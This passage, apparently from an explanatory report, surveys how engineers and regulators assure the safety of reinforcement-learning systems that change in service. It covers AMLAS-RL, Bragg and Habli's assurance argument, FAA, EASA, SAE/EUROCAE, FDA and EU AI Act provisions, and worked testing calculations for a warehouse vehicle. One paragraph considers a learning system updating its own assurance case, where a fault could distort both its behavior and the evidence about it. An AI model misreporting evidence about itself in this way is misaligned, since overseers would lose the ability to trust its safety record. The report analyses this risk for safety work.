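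Senczyszyn and colleagues don't give the number of runs. If the 95% came from 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Training on one condition can also damage behavior in another, so engineers would have to test the retrained policy again in calm air and with the new obstacles. Analysts still have to choose the subtasks by hand, and they can easily overlook a hazard that falls between two subtasks. The paper lists automatic discovery of subtasks and adaptation during operation as future work.

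### An argument with room for updates

Seven years before AMLAS-RL, Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed an argument for systems that do change in service. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that links claims to the reasoning and context behind them. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Four claims support it:

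- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When it learns, it changes to another safe configuration.
- If it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

AMLAS-RL lacks the second claim. Bragg and Habli interpret this claim to mean that learning adds no new hazardous behavior. That wording is too weak for a stochastic policy, because an update can make an existing hazard more frequent without adding a new one, as the single update at the pallet did. The claim needs a numerical limit on each hazard, applied both to each update and to the total change since validation.

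The third claim covers more than switching off. Bragg and Habli give the example of a self-driving car that keeps control until its speed and surroundings allow a safe handover, because handing over immediately could be more dangerous than driving on. The evidence for this claim has to include the time between the first warning sign and the point when a safe transition is no longer possible.

Bragg and Habli leave all the evidence to later work, so their diagram shows what engineers would have to prove but not whether they can prove it. They also say that tight limits on learning make analysis possible but may prevent the system from finding a safer way to act. They suggest letting it learn from mistakes in a simulator, though simulators differ from reality.

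Some researchers have asked whether a learning system could update its own assurance case, an idea they call highly contentious. Such updates would keep the argument current as the policy changes. However, a fault in the learning system could then distort both its behavior and the evidence about that behavior. An independent program that repeats fixed tests and enters the results in the assurance case would avoid part of this problem.

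### Aviation rules for learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its approach on whether a system changes in service. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. Designers of learned AI may collect data in service and train an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often they can release updates.

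The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of an AI system that keeps learning in service. Designers would instead have to assure the learning itself, and regulators might need new rules for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA gives this work a lower priority, and its 2024 roadmap expected it to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years. The FAA thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years for highly critical systems that stop learning before deployment. It planned to update the roadmap periodically, but no later version appears to have come out by December 2026.

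A frozen stochastic policy only partly fits this division. It counts as learned AI because it is static in service, but the FAA also describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". The FAA calls for testing tools compatible with the "stochastic nature of AI" but does not set out how to limit the probability of a sampled action. A policy fits the learned AI category much better if sampling is switched off and it runs on hardware that gives repeatable scores.

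The FAA also asks why a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance is only the backup. For the warehouse vehicle, the reason is that a vehicle that always stops is safe but makes no deliveries. The designer then has to show that the fallback is safe in the situations where it takes over, which may be much harder than the ones in which engineers tested it.

The FAA learns from individual low-risk projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complies with existing rules. Pilots can ignore its suggestions, so the project provides little evidence about how to certify a network that moves the controls.

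A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the first detailed industry standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service and excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A second issue would add reinforcement learning. The committee had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to address and was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

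Unlike the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before approving many applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the guidance it had issued by 2024 concentrated on supervised learning before deployment. The network used in flight must be static and under strict version control, and a change to its hardware or software platform requires an analysis of which evidence still holds. This analysis is a sensible precaution for a policy whose scores depend on the order in which numbers are added. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data.

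In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. Comments closed on August 12. The paper is exploratory guidance, and work on binding rules is less advanced. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's first formal proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension. As of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to comments on that proposal or issued a second one for individual areas of aviation.

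EASA expects operators to monitor a system after approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift and unexpected behavior. An applicant could propose the kinds of monitor described earlier, but monitoring a fixed system for drift is not the same as having permission to let it learn.

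### Planned changes in medicine and EU law

Since the end of 2022, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

In its final guidance on such plans for AI software, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts. A description lists the intended modifications. A protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each one. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each modification alone and of all of them together. Assessing them together is a good requirement because changes that each look beneficial can do harm in combination, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o did.

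The guidance allows for automatic software updates but recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. "The policy will improve with experience" would not be specific enough. The manufacturer of a health app could instead plan to refit the model every Sunday on pooled data, keep the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, and reject any update that fails a stated test. This plan would cover later updates well. The guidance has no separate rules for sampled actions or for exploration on patients, so the manufacturer would have to address both in the protocol.

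The EU AI Act of 2024 contains a similar provision for high-risk systems. A provider must normally repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements, after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider cannot know the future parameters, so in practice it can only predetermine the learning method and the limits on performance. Deciding how wide those limits may be is difficult, and the article gives no rule for it.

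Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, which suits a stochastic policy better than a demand for identical outputs. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence a learning system's future inputs, which addresses part of the feedback loop in online learning.

The AI Act's provision on planned changes, in Article 43, does not automatically apply to aviation. The Act applies to aircraft mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA describes its proposal as a response to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. That section contains Articles 9 and 15 but not Article 43, so EASA would have to write its own rule to exempt planned changes from further approval.

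| Text | Random outputs | Later updates | Exploration in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Calls for suitable methods but sets no limits | Assures each version; leaves learning in service to research | No separate treatment |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, seventh draft | Leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue | Excludes online learning | Excluded with online learning |
| EASA guidance up to 2024 | Sets performance targets and asks for error bounds | Requires a static, version-controlled model | Excluded, because training takes place beforehand |
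| FDA guidance on change plans (2024) | No separate rules | Allows planned changes without a new submission | No separate rules |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Requires probabilistic thresholds in tests | Exempts predetermined changes from a new assessment | Covers only the feedback loops it may cause |

### Can approving a process replace approving each version?

The FAA's treatment of learned AI and the FDA's change plans are less opposed than they seem. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer still tests each modification against criteria the FDA has accepted, but the FDA gives up the chance to review the results before release. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a fixed set of tests can replace a reviewer.

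A test plan approved in advance can limit wrong approvals caused by random errors in testing. Suppose a learning process produces 1,750 candidates a year, one every five hours, and each must show a collision rate below 1 in 10,000. If the plan requires 29,956 collision-free runs, a candidate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. To keep the chance of even one wrong approval in the year below 5%, the plan would need about 104,600 collision-free runs per candidate. At 10 seconds a run, finishing within the five-hour cycle would take 59 simulators instead of 17. A regulator could check this calculation once and let software apply the test to each candidate.

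Running more tests does not reveal an error that all the tests share. If the simulator has no wet floors, all 1,750 candidates can pass and still skid on a real wet floor. Learning makes this worse, because a policy trained in the same simulator may learn to rely on the simulator's errors. A human reviewer might notice that a test is missing, although OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

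Limits on the learning procedure are a poor basis for a single approval. As the KL divergence calculations showed, a policy's failure rate can move far from the tested one even when the updates are small and the training algorithm is trusted. A limit on the policy's behavior is a much stronger basis because it holds for every version that learning could produce. Oralytics set such a limit by bounding the probability of sending a prompt.

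The warehouse vehicle could have one too, with a shield that removes "continue" whenever the sensors detect a pallet. After any update, the vehicle would then still have to brake or steer. On the wet floor from the earlier example, the worst policy that learning could produce would always brake and would collide in 1% of encounters. If the operators can accept that rate, they can approve the learning process once for this hazard. If they need a rate of 1 in 10,000, they have to improve the brakes, lower the speed limit or go back to testing each version.

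The limit holds only while the shield detects the pallet. The shield would miss transparent crates, and it might miss ordinary pallets after someone replaces the sensor. A process approval therefore has to specify which changes end it. For the vehicle, these would include any change to the shield, the sensors, the list of actions, the reward or the speed limit, because the 1% figure may not hold after such a change. Updates to the network's parameters could continue without a new approval.

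Exploration needs the same kind of limit. Testing the policy with its exploratory actions included can estimate how often those actions cause harm in known situations, but exploration involves trying actions for which evidence is scarce. The approval must therefore restrict the vehicle to actions already judged acceptable, or require a person to authorize the attempt.
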